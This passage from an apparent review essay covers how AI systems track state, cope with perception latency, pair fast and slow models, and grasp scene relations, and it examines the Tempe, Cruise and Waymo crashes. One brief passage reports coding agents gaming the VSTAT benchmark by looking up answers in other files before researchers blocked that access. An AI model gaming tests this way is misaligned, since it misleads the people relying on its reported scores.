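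Other researchers compress the video into a memory that never grows. *Towards a Dynamic and Fixed-budget Memory Bank for Efficient Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) describes a system that discards redundant visual tokens and fits an hour of video into 12,000 tokens. It improved average accuracy by 3.2% on streaming tests. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) presents a system that looks up stored evidence and works it into a compact latent memory that changes as the video continues. A compact summary that changes with each new observation is closer in form to the belief in a Bayes filter than a growing file of notes is. But people can read the notes to find an event the model got wrong, which is much harder with a latent memory.

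### What an answer reveals about the model's state

A model can give the right answer without tracking anything, for example by guessing the most common answer or seeing through a transparent cup. Before Yu and colleagues blocked their coding agents from the computer's other files, the agents scored about 87% on VSTAT by looking up the answers.

Wrong answers can also mislead, because a model may fail at a task it is able to do. Molmo2 could track the cards, but didn't do so until Liu and Lee trained it to write the track down first. In videos where the cups never moved, the Gemini 3 models often gave the wrong cup when asked where the ball was at the end, because they listed swaps that hadn't happened. They were nearly always right when asked where the ball was at the start, which has the same answer, so they had the information they needed and failed to use it.

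Asking a model the same question repeatedly during a video reveals more than asking it once. A model that keeps a running state should change its answer when something relevant happens and otherwise stick to it. Venkatraman and colleagues gave models longer and longer portions of the same video, and existing models' answers fluctuated. Even consistently correct answers wouldn't prove that a model carried its state forward, since it could work out each answer afresh from the frames. A tester could check this only by asking again once the model no longer had access to the relevant frames.

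## Can AI systems perceive and act fast enough?

Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour captures an image of a cyclist waiting 20 metres ahead, and its detector reports that distance correctly. If the detector takes 200 milliseconds to process the image, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time, and the cyclist is about 17 metres away when the report arrives. If processing takes 2.9 seconds, the car travels 40 metres and reaches the cyclist before the report arrives.

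The delay can also be longer than the processing time, because the car has to use each result until the next one arrives. A detector that takes 0.7 seconds per image produces a result that is 0.7 seconds old when it appears and 1.4 seconds old just before the next one replaces it. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 10 metres in 0.7 seconds and 19 metres in 1.4 seconds.

### Scoring an answer against the present

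The usual tests of detectors ignore all this. They compare each output with the image that produced it, however long the computation took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed comparing it with the world at the moment of scoring instead. The video plays in real time, and at every frame the scorer takes whatever output the system finished most recently:

$$L_{\text{streaming}}=L\bigl(\{(y_i,\ \hat y_{\varphi(t_i)})\}_{i=1}^{T}\bigr)$$

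Here $y_i$ is the true state of the scene at time $t_i$, $\varphi(t_i)$ identifies the last output the system finished before then, and $L$ is any ordinary scoring function. If the system is still computing at $t_i$, it is scored on its previous output.

Li and colleagues tested this on videos of city driving at 30 frames a second, using one graphics card. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, reports fewer false ones and places its boxes more accurately.

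| System | Time per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, scored the usual way | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| The same detector, scored against the present | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, using images a fifth as wide | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector that sometimes waits for a fresh frame | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Medium detector on larger images, with waiting and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

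Engineers often define "real-time" as finishing each image before the next one arrives. The fast detector did this but missed nearly all the small objects. The best detector was neither the fastest nor the slowest.

A detector can sometimes produce more current results by waiting for the next frame. Suppose frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and the detector needs 50 to process each one. When it finishes the first frame, the newest one is already 17 milliseconds old. If it starts on that frame immediately, its result will be 67 milliseconds old when it finishes. If it waits for the next frame, its result will be only 50 milliseconds old.

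Forecasting helped more. A Kalman filter moved each bounding box to the object's predicted current position, much as people may compensate for delays in their own senses. Because the filter made up for part of the delay, a slower but more accurate detector became worth using.

The researchers simulated an unlimited number of graphics cards, which raised the score only to 20.3. Extra cards let a system process more frames at once, but each frame still takes just as long. The card they used is now several generations old, so these times are out of date, although the trade-off remains.

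Later systems build the forecast into the detector. *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes StreamYOLO, which predicts where objects will be when its output is ready, and Transtreaming, which predicts several future moments to allow for varying delays. *ADPerf* (2025) found that delays do vary in the Apollo and Autoware driving systems, where detection tends to take longer when there are more objects. A car's detections may therefore be most out of date on crowded streets.

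The forecast also has to cover the time taken by steps after detection. If planning takes another 100 milliseconds, the planner needs a prediction of where the cyclist will be when the plan is ready.

### Realtime-Bench and its three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether general-purpose models can complete whole tasks while the environment keeps changing. It includes 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction without bidding over $3,600, and 20 games, such as steering a moving snake to five apples. The 12 models tested receive a screenshot at most once a second and respond with actions such as clicks and key presses.

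The researchers ran the tasks with three different clocks. With the wall clock, the auction or game continues in real time while the model computes. With the paused clock, it stops until the model has chosen an action. The wall clock is the realistic one, but it partly measures how fast the provider's servers are. The token clock removes that influence by charging a fixed amount of simulated time for each token the model generates:

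$$\Delta t=\frac{n}{Bf}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, including reasoning tokens, $B$ is the number of tokens allowed per screenshot, and $f$ is the number of screenshots per second. In the main experiment, $B$ was 64 and $f$ was 1. A model that generates 640 tokens before acting therefore acts 640/64 = 10 seconds late, however fast its hardware is.

The highest success rate with the wall clock was 44%, in GPT-6 Astra's best run. At high reasoning effort, Astra completed the same 36% of tasks in all three runs and failed the same 50% every time. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, Astra would have completed only about 8% of them in all three runs. The outcome therefore depended much more on the task than on luck.

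Many of the failures were on tasks that the models could do with more time. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused. With the wall clock running, Claude completed 14% and Gemini 24% in a single run. The researchers tried six models with all three clocks, and at low reasoning effort the success rates were:

| | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
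|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 16% |

One task is worth 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI built for quick conversation, did no worse under time pressure, but it could do few of the tasks even without it. The fastest model, Jev 1.13, took about half a second per decision and completed on average 12% of the web tasks, the only ones the researchers gave it.

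More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when it was running. With the token clock, high effort lowered Claude's score from 44% to 30% and raised Kimi's from 24% to 36%. In one game of gomoku (five in a row), Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had 10 seconds to move, then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates.

Tang and colleagues emphasise that a gap remains even when server speed no longer counts, but its size depends on how many tokens per second the token clock allows. When they doubled the rate from 64 to 128, Kimi's score at low effort rose from 24% to 58%, almost as high as with the clock paused. Faster hardware might therefore solve much of Kimi's problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score barely changed with the token rate, yet it still fell by half under the wall clock. Most of its delay presumably came from things the token clock doesn't count,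 such as processing the screenshot and sending data to and from the server.

The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra classify 2,326 failures by their main cause. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting when the model should have waited or waiting when it should have acted, and 9% to missing a change. In one example of a missed change, GPT-5.6 Sol had closed bookings for a cancelled cruise, an update reopened them, and the model moved on without closing them again. These percentages are rough because Astra's own failures were among those it classified.

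### People against models

People from a group of 27 also made five attempts at each task. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best model 31.7%. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and Astra 52.2%.

In the game, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. Even with the fastest of these models driving, the car in the first example would travel 40 metres between actions.

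The web result is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules, but participants had unlimited time to read the instructions before starting. They also had to use a mouse and keyboard, whereas the benchmark didn't count the time taken to carry out the models' clicks and text entry. Results on the web tasks therefore probably depend on form-filling speed as well as understanding.

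The setup also differs from the physical world, as it involves no robot and nothing in the tasks has weight or momentum. The models see one frame a second, so an enemy in a game can change direction between screenshots, which puts the models at a disadvantage even when the clock is paused. However, the software marks the clickable parts of each screen and describes them in text, so the models rarely have to find a button by sight.

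### Driving a real car

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models by having them drive a Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre course marked with cones in a parking lot, with a person ready to brake. A model could request a camera image, then send a steering angle, a speed and a duration. The car carried out that command while the model worked out the next one, and braked if the command ended before the next one arrived.

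The median wait for a new command ranged from 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. By the time the car accepted a command from Astra, it had typically moved about 4 metres since the camera took the latest image Astra received. Fable's commands always ran out before it sent new ones, so its car kept stopping. Stopping also made steering worse, because the wheel took about twice as long to turn when the car was stationary.

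Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, after slowing to between 0.5 and 0.8 metres a second and requesting 33 images instead of 13. It took 4 minutes and 44 seconds, while the researchers estimate that a person would need well under a minute. Driving slowly can compensate for latency in an empty parking lot, but on a road other vehicles keep moving at their own speed. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 68 metres during Astra's 4.9-second delay.

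In eight of the eleven attempts, the other models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Faster hardware would not have corrected that mistake, so speed wasn't the main reason they failed. Each model had only one trial, with up to three attempts. The results are also weak evidence about commercial driverless cars, whose specialised detectors and trackers update many times a second.

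### Taking in and responding at the same time

Some of the delay in conversational systems comes from turn-taking. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate component detects when the user has stopped talking and only then passes the speech to the model. While the model is responding, it receives nothing new unless someone interrupts it.

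Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, published in May 2026, describes a model that works in slices of 200 milliseconds. The system adds each slice of sound, along with any video or text from the same interval, to a running record in the server's memory. The model then generates the next 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech or silence. By then another slice of input is ready, including anything that happened while the model was speaking.

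The model can therefore respond to events it detects in the video without waiting for a spoken cue. If someone asks it to count push-ups, it can say each number as the push-up happens. A system that waits for speech might acknowledge the request and then stay silent.

In the company's own tests, the model began its replies after 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at their fastest settings. These times are good for conversation, but 0.40 seconds is twice the typical human reaction time of 0.20 seconds that Li and colleagues cite.

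The drawback is that the model has to finish each slice before the next is due. It has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, and the company's larger models are still too slow to run this way. On BigBench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning, the model answered 75.7% of questions correctly by itself, while GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% with high reasoning effort.

Continuous input didn't make the model better at answering questions about video, either. It scored 54.0% on one test, compared with 57.5% for GPT-Realtime-2 at its fastest setting. It processes images without a large separate encoder, which saves time, but The Decoder notes that this could limit its ability to pick up details such as text. Long sessions are also difficult because an hour contains 18,000 slices.

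### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

Thinking Machines recovers most of the missing reasoning by adding a second model. When a question is too hard to answer immediately, the fast model sends the whole conversation to a slower one, keeps talking, and works the results in as they arrive. The second model raised the score on BigBench Audio from 75.7% to 96.5%.

OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, also passes hard questions to a slower model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live scored 84.2% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice system. It also reports that OpenAI published no latency measurements.

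In *DuplexOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what the fast and slow models each contribute. The fast model works in slices of 480 milliseconds. For each slice, it takes in the latest sound, one video frame, the conversation so far and anything the slow model has sent back. It then produces the next 480 milliseconds of speech and a signal that can start or stop the slow model. For example, if the user asks for a calculation and then adds a condition, the fast model can stop the first calculation and request a new one.

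| | Handling of interruptions and overlapping speech | BigBench Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| Weaker slow model | 72.1% | 50.3% |
| Fast model only | 65.2% | 22.2% |

The fast model manages the conversation almost as well by itself, but it can hardly reason. The slow model scored only 58.9% when it processed the audio directly, so it also benefits from how the fast model prepares the question.

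DuplexOmni's response latency was 0.506 seconds. Response latency may not show how soon a useful answer arrives, because a system can start talking long before its slow model has an answer. If a driver asks whether it's safe to pull out, hearing "let me check" after half a second doesn't help.

DuplexOmni's speed also came with weaker perception. On a test of combined sight and sound, it scored 53.8%, while MiniCPM-o 4.5, which responds just as quickly, scored 80.2%. Huang and colleagues blame a shortage of video training data. DuplexOmni also had a word error rate of 25.1% on utterances of one to five words, compared with 7.8% for Gemini Live. That would be a serious weakness in a robot, since spoken warnings tend to be short.

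### Robots that act while a larger model thinks

A robot controlled by a large vision-language model has the same problem as the car in the parking lot, on a shorter timescale. The model processes an image and an instruction, and a smaller network called an action head turns the result into movements. If the two run one after the other, a larger vision-language model makes the robot slower to react.

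*Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs the large model and the action head in parallel. The large model processes an image whenever it is free and publishes its latest result. Every 50 milliseconds, the action head combines the most recent result with a fresh camera image and the current position of the robot's joints, then outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot skips any movements that are already overdue and switches to a newer sequence as soon as one arrives.

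The action head therefore receives two inputs from different moments, which never happens in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues prepare it for this by pairing each training image with the large model's output for an earlier image. They vary the time between the two images at random, up to the longest gap they had measured on the running system.

In simulation, the robot updated its movements 20 times a second whether the large model had 0.8 billion or 8 billion parameters. When the two parts ran in sequence instead, the rate fell from 9.7 to 4.1 times a second as the model grew. The faster setup raised success rates by only 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. The improvement was larger on a real humanoid, where successes rose from 16 to 23 out of 24 pick-and-place trials.

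Other designs differ mainly in what the slow part passes on. In *ABot-N1* (2026), a navigation system, the slow part marks a goal as a point in the camera image, and a smaller model steers towards that point until the next update. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) mentions two methods that deal directly with old information. VLASH predicts where the robot will be when a movement starts, and A2C2 uses the current observation to correct movements the robot has already planned.

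None of these designs speeds up the slow model. If a toy car slides a few centimetres while a robot is reaching for it, the action head can adjust because the new position appears in its own images. But if someone swaps the car for a different toy, or tells the robot to stop, the robot may keep reaching until the slow model has processed the change. The action head can respond sooner only if it was trained to recognise that kind of change by itself.

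## Can machines tell how the things in a scene relate, and what happens when they cannot?

A toddler beside a kitchen table is holding a corner of the tablecloth, and a pot of hot soup is on the cloth. A perfect object detector would list the child, table, cloth and pot, with their exact positions. The list would miss the danger, which comes from two relations: the child is holding the cloth, and the pot is on it. If she were holding a napkin that lay next to the cloth, the list would be almost the same, but she couldn't pull the pot down by tugging on it.

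Spatial relations, such as "behind" or "between", describe where things are relative to one another. A system can often calculate them from positions, although some depend on the viewpoint. Contact and support are physical relations that determine what else will move when one thing moves. A hand resting on a cup looks much like a hand just above it, but only the resting hand can tip the cup over.

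Another kind of relation is who does what to whom, which differs between a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog even if the animals are in the same places. Rules also link things that aren't physically connected. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and the cars around it have to stop and wait. In most states, oncoming cars on the far side of a central barrier are exempt.

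Relations quickly outnumber objects. Twenty objects form 380 ordered pairs, and there are 3,420 ways for one of them to be between two others. Nearly all of these relations are irrelevant at any moment, so a system has to find the few that matter.

### What's wrong with this picture?

In 2011, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing machines for consciousness with a question from children's puzzle books, "What's wrong with this picture?" Their Scientific American article, *A Test for Consciousness*, gives examples that any six-year-old would find ridiculous, such as an ice-skater on a living-room rug. Their theory holds that a conscious system has to integrate a great deal of information into a single whole. This integration is difficult to measure from a machine's wiring, so they looked for a practical task that seemed to require it.

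The test has two versions. In one, the tester blacks out the middle third of several photographs and shuffles the left and right sides. Only one of the new combinations has two sides from the same photograph, and the machine has to find it. The black strip stops the machine from matching lines or colours across the join. In the other, the tester inserts objects into several pictures, and the machine has to find the picture where the object doesn't belong.

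Some of these puzzles don't require any grasp of relations. In one, a potted plant sits where a computer's keyboard should be, and a program could flag that just from knowing which objects usually appear together. A hammer hanging in mid-air above a workbench is a better test, because hammers and workbenches do belong together and the only thing wrong is that nothing is holding the hammer up. Koch and Tononi accepted that a program might pass any one test through statistical shortcuts, but they expected the machines of the time to fail a large and varied set.

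They also predicted that cars would soon drive largely by themselves but still fail to recognize that a giant banana beside a petrol station was out of place. Answering every such question, they argued, would take countless dedicated software modules that nobody could build in advance. They were roughly right about the driving. But when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it included an example in which the model correctly explained what was unusual about a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi. This was a single hand-picked example, but the model answered without a module built for that scene.

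Koch and Tononi thought that a single integrated system could pass their tests, and that such a machine would be conscious. But a good score doesn't show that a machine is conscious. In their theory, consciousness depends on how the machine's parts are connected, and a correct answer about a picture doesn't reveal that.

### The same words in a different order

A stricter test of relations keeps the objects the same and changes only their arrangement. *Winoground* (2022) does this with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption has its own photograph. The benchmark has 400 of these sets, according to *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023).

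The model gives every combination of caption $C$ and image $I$ a score $s$ for how well they match. To pass a set completely, it must score both correct combinations higher than both wrong ones:

$$\min\{s(C_1,I_1),\,s(C_2,I_2)\}>\max\{s(C_1,I_2),\,s(C_2,I_1)\}$$

A model that scores at random will pass one set in six, or 17%, because there are six ways to choose two combinations out of four. People passed about 86% of the sets, and none of the models tested in 2022 did better than chance. Of the sets whose two photographs came from the same series, people passed 91% and the best model passed 13%. CLIP, whose image encoder many later multimodal models use, passed none of these.

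Some failures were not about relations. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the sets need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual wording. People passed only 41% of a small group of sets that depended on pragmatics, or what a speaker implies without saying it.

In a related word-order test in 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked models to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and CLIP did little better than guessing. They attributed this to its training, in which CLIP learned to pick a picture's caption out of thousands. Usually only one of those captions mentions both a horse and grass, so the model rarely has to work out which is eating. But the test was also flawed, because a program can often reject an implausible caption, such as the one about grass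 eating a horse, without looking at the picture.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4.1 scored higher than people on Winoground under a more lenient scoring method. This method assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which leaves only two ways to match them, so guessing would succeed half the time. Even so, the 2022 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do with a pair of photographs.

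### Finding the way around a room

VSI-Bench tests for something closer to a lasting map of a place, which matching captions to photographs doesn't require. It uses video from a camera moving through real indoor spaces. *SpatialMind* (2026) describes it as having more than 5,000 questions, some multiple-choice and some with numerical answers. A question might ask how many metres the sofa is from the door, or whether the fridge would be to the left or right of someone standing at the sofa and facing the television.

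A numerical answer earns a tenth of full credit for each of ten error tolerances it meets, from 50% down to 5%. If the true distance is 3 metres and the model answers 4, the error is about 33%, which meets the four loosest tolerances and earns 40%.

*On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports overall benchmark scores of 49.1% for GPT-5 and 52.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People averaged about 79% when the benchmark's designers tested them on a smaller sample. The overall scores understate the gap in handling relations because they include questions about measurements, which people are bad at estimating by eye. People scored below 50% on distances in metres and on room size, and Gemini slightly outscored them on room size. But they scored about 95% on relative direction and route planning, where Gemini scored 42.4% and 46.8%.

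Small models trained for spatial questions score much higher. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and *SpatialMind* reports 72.3% for one with 10 billion. Some of this may come from training on similar questions, since *SpatialSpeak*'s training data included a large collection of them. *SpatialSpeak* uses a newer test, ReVSI, as its main measure.

The questions in MindCube require combining several views of the same place, including when one object hides another. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports scores of 94.5% for people, 63.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 76.2% for its own specialised model.

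VSI-Bench and MindCube mainly test where things are. EscherVerse also tests physical dynamics and people's intentions, including contact and who does what to whom. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports that eleven people each answered all 8,000 questions, with an average score of 90.6% and a lowest score of 84.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.3%. These people had helped build the benchmark as annotators, which may have raised their scores.

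The general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2025, and later ones may do better. None of the tests covers rules like the stop-arm rule.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's records.

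The sensors detected her in time. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 kilometres an hour and was roughly 110 metres from the point of impact. It could have stopped within about 30 metres of hard braking. But the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
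| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Two features of the design explain this pattern. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Each label also came with assumptions about where the object was going. The software normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, but it assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

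Without her earlier positions, the software couldn't estimate how fast she was moving sideways or project her path across the road. The tracker that lost a cyclist behind parked vans matched him to someone else's box, whereas Uber's software kept detecting the right object but discarded its earlier positions.

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk where she crossed, because the design did not account for jaywalkers. So the software did represent a relation between road users and road markings, but its designers had treated a rule about where people should cross as a description of where they do. A person pushing a bicycle is also hard to classify when each object can have only one label.

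The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking couldn't prevent this one, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

The car was doing 63 kilometres an hour just before it hit her. If it had braked at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 28. (This ignores the time the brakes take to reach full force, so the real figure would be higher.)

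Other failures had nothing to do with perception. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of operators. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The pedestrian had taken drugs that can impair judgement. Arizona had also done too little to supervise the testing.

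Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version. According to Uber, this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version included other changes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history, but it does suggest that the sensor data contained enough information to avoid the crash.

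### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path, then dragged her along the road. Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and made public. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash in a partly redacted report. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines their timelines and disagrees with some of their conclusions.

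The woman was crossing against the signal. She had already walked across the Cruise car's lane when oncoming traffic forced her to stop in the next one, where a Nissan was approaching. The Cruise car was tracking both, and almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked each path only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, not with the other path.

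Checking for such collisions would take a manageable number of comparisons. With 20 other road users, a car has to compare 20 paths with its own, and comparing those 20 paths with one another adds 190 pairs. Predicting where a person will end up after being hit is much harder, but the car could have slowed down without knowing that.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car's camera recorded the impact, but its software soon tracked her only intermittently. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car started to brake about half a second later, when it detected something in the road ahead, and hit her at 30 kilometres an hour.

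Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. People take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would then have needed at least another 1.1 seconds to stop. Even a driver who responded in 2 seconds would have needed at least 3.1 seconds in total, and only 2.9 were available. Koopman objects that the industry justifies these cars by their superior sensors and reaction times, so a slow human driver is a strange standard to judge them by. He also points out that the car had more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived.

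The software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact had occurred, which it worked out from the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although she had gone under the front.

A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software didn't classify the position as a place to stop. The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then set off again and dragged her about 6 metres.

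Throughout this time, one of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs. The software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them. A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. Eventually the software detected that the wheels were turning by different amounts, treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car. Together, these signals were strong evidence that someone was trapped underneath, but the software never combined them.

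The error here was in the woman's position, whereas the trouble in Tempe began with labels. Exponent found that the failure to classify her consistently hadn't affected the response, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The software needed to represent that she was under the car, but it had placed her at the side.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* explains how the cars' response to a collision depended on the point of impact and the other road users involved. In a description NHTSA quotes, Cruise said the fault could arise after a collision with any pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

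Some of the failures were human. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise had designed the car to move after a crash without waiting for its remote staff, and it was already pulling over when they connected within five seconds. The next day, company representatives met regulators and did not point out that the car had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees already knew. The representatives had meant to let a video show it, but poor internet connections interfered with several of the meetings. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

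### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, reports emerged that Waymo's driverless cars were passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a car in Austin that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by mid-November, and in December it issued a recall covering more than 3,000 cars. (A software fix for a safety defect counts as a recall in the US, even if the cars already have it.)

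By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, including some after the recall (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked on 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

The query does not establish that the software fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based partly on NHTSA's filing, reports Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is only modest evidence that the problem has gone away, because schools close for much of the summer and a violation nobody recorded can't lead to a citation.

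According to Claims Journal, the defect could make a car pass a bus after initially slowing or stopping. This suggests that the cars often detected a reason to stop but didn't follow the rule long enough. A car must stay stopped until the bus withdraws its signals, even if no child is in sight and other traffic is moving.

In the best-documented incident, by contrast, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended.

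In this case the sensors had captured the relevant evidence, and the software had identified the right possibility, but not with certainty. The decision then depended on a person, who got it wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The other incidents may have had different causes, which NHTSA is still investigating. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the district met in December to discuss collecting data on different light patterns, so recognising the signals may have been part of the problem. The district had also proposed a simpler remedy, asking Waymo not to operate while school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to a statement from the district reported in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

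### How often does this happen?

These cases show how driving software can fail, but not how often it does or whether people do better. In its defence, Waymo pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, compared with about two dozen by its own cars. But because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, these totals don't show which is more likely to commit a violation.

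Waymo's cars committed two dozen violations in about half a school year. At the old rate, human drivers would have committed about 5,000 in that time. By this rough calculation, Waymo's cars had a lower rate than people only if they accounted for more than about 1 in 200 encounters with stopped buses. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of such encounters a week, but that figure covers the whole country. The district has also reduced violations by human drivers, so Waymo's cars would need an even lower rate to do better than people.

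Waymo's crash rates look much better. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and the human figures depend partly on estimates of how many crashes go unreported, but that doesn't easily explain differences this large.

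There is much less evidence on deaths. People in the US have about 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, so they would normally have two or three over the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo had covered by February 2026. Even a record of no fatal accidents over that distance would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human average.

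A single crash can also be compared with what a human driver would have done, but the result depends on how we assume that driver would react. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a girl who ran into the road near her school from behind a double-parked SUV. She had only minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement, which Blad quotes, that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 kilometres an hour to under 10, and that an attentive person would have hit her at about 23. If so, the car's quick reaction reduced the energy of the impact by more than 80%.

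However, Waymo seems to assume that the human driver in its comparison would have approached at the same speed. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time. This is partly a question about relations, since a parked SUV is more likely to hide a child when it is outside a school in the morning.

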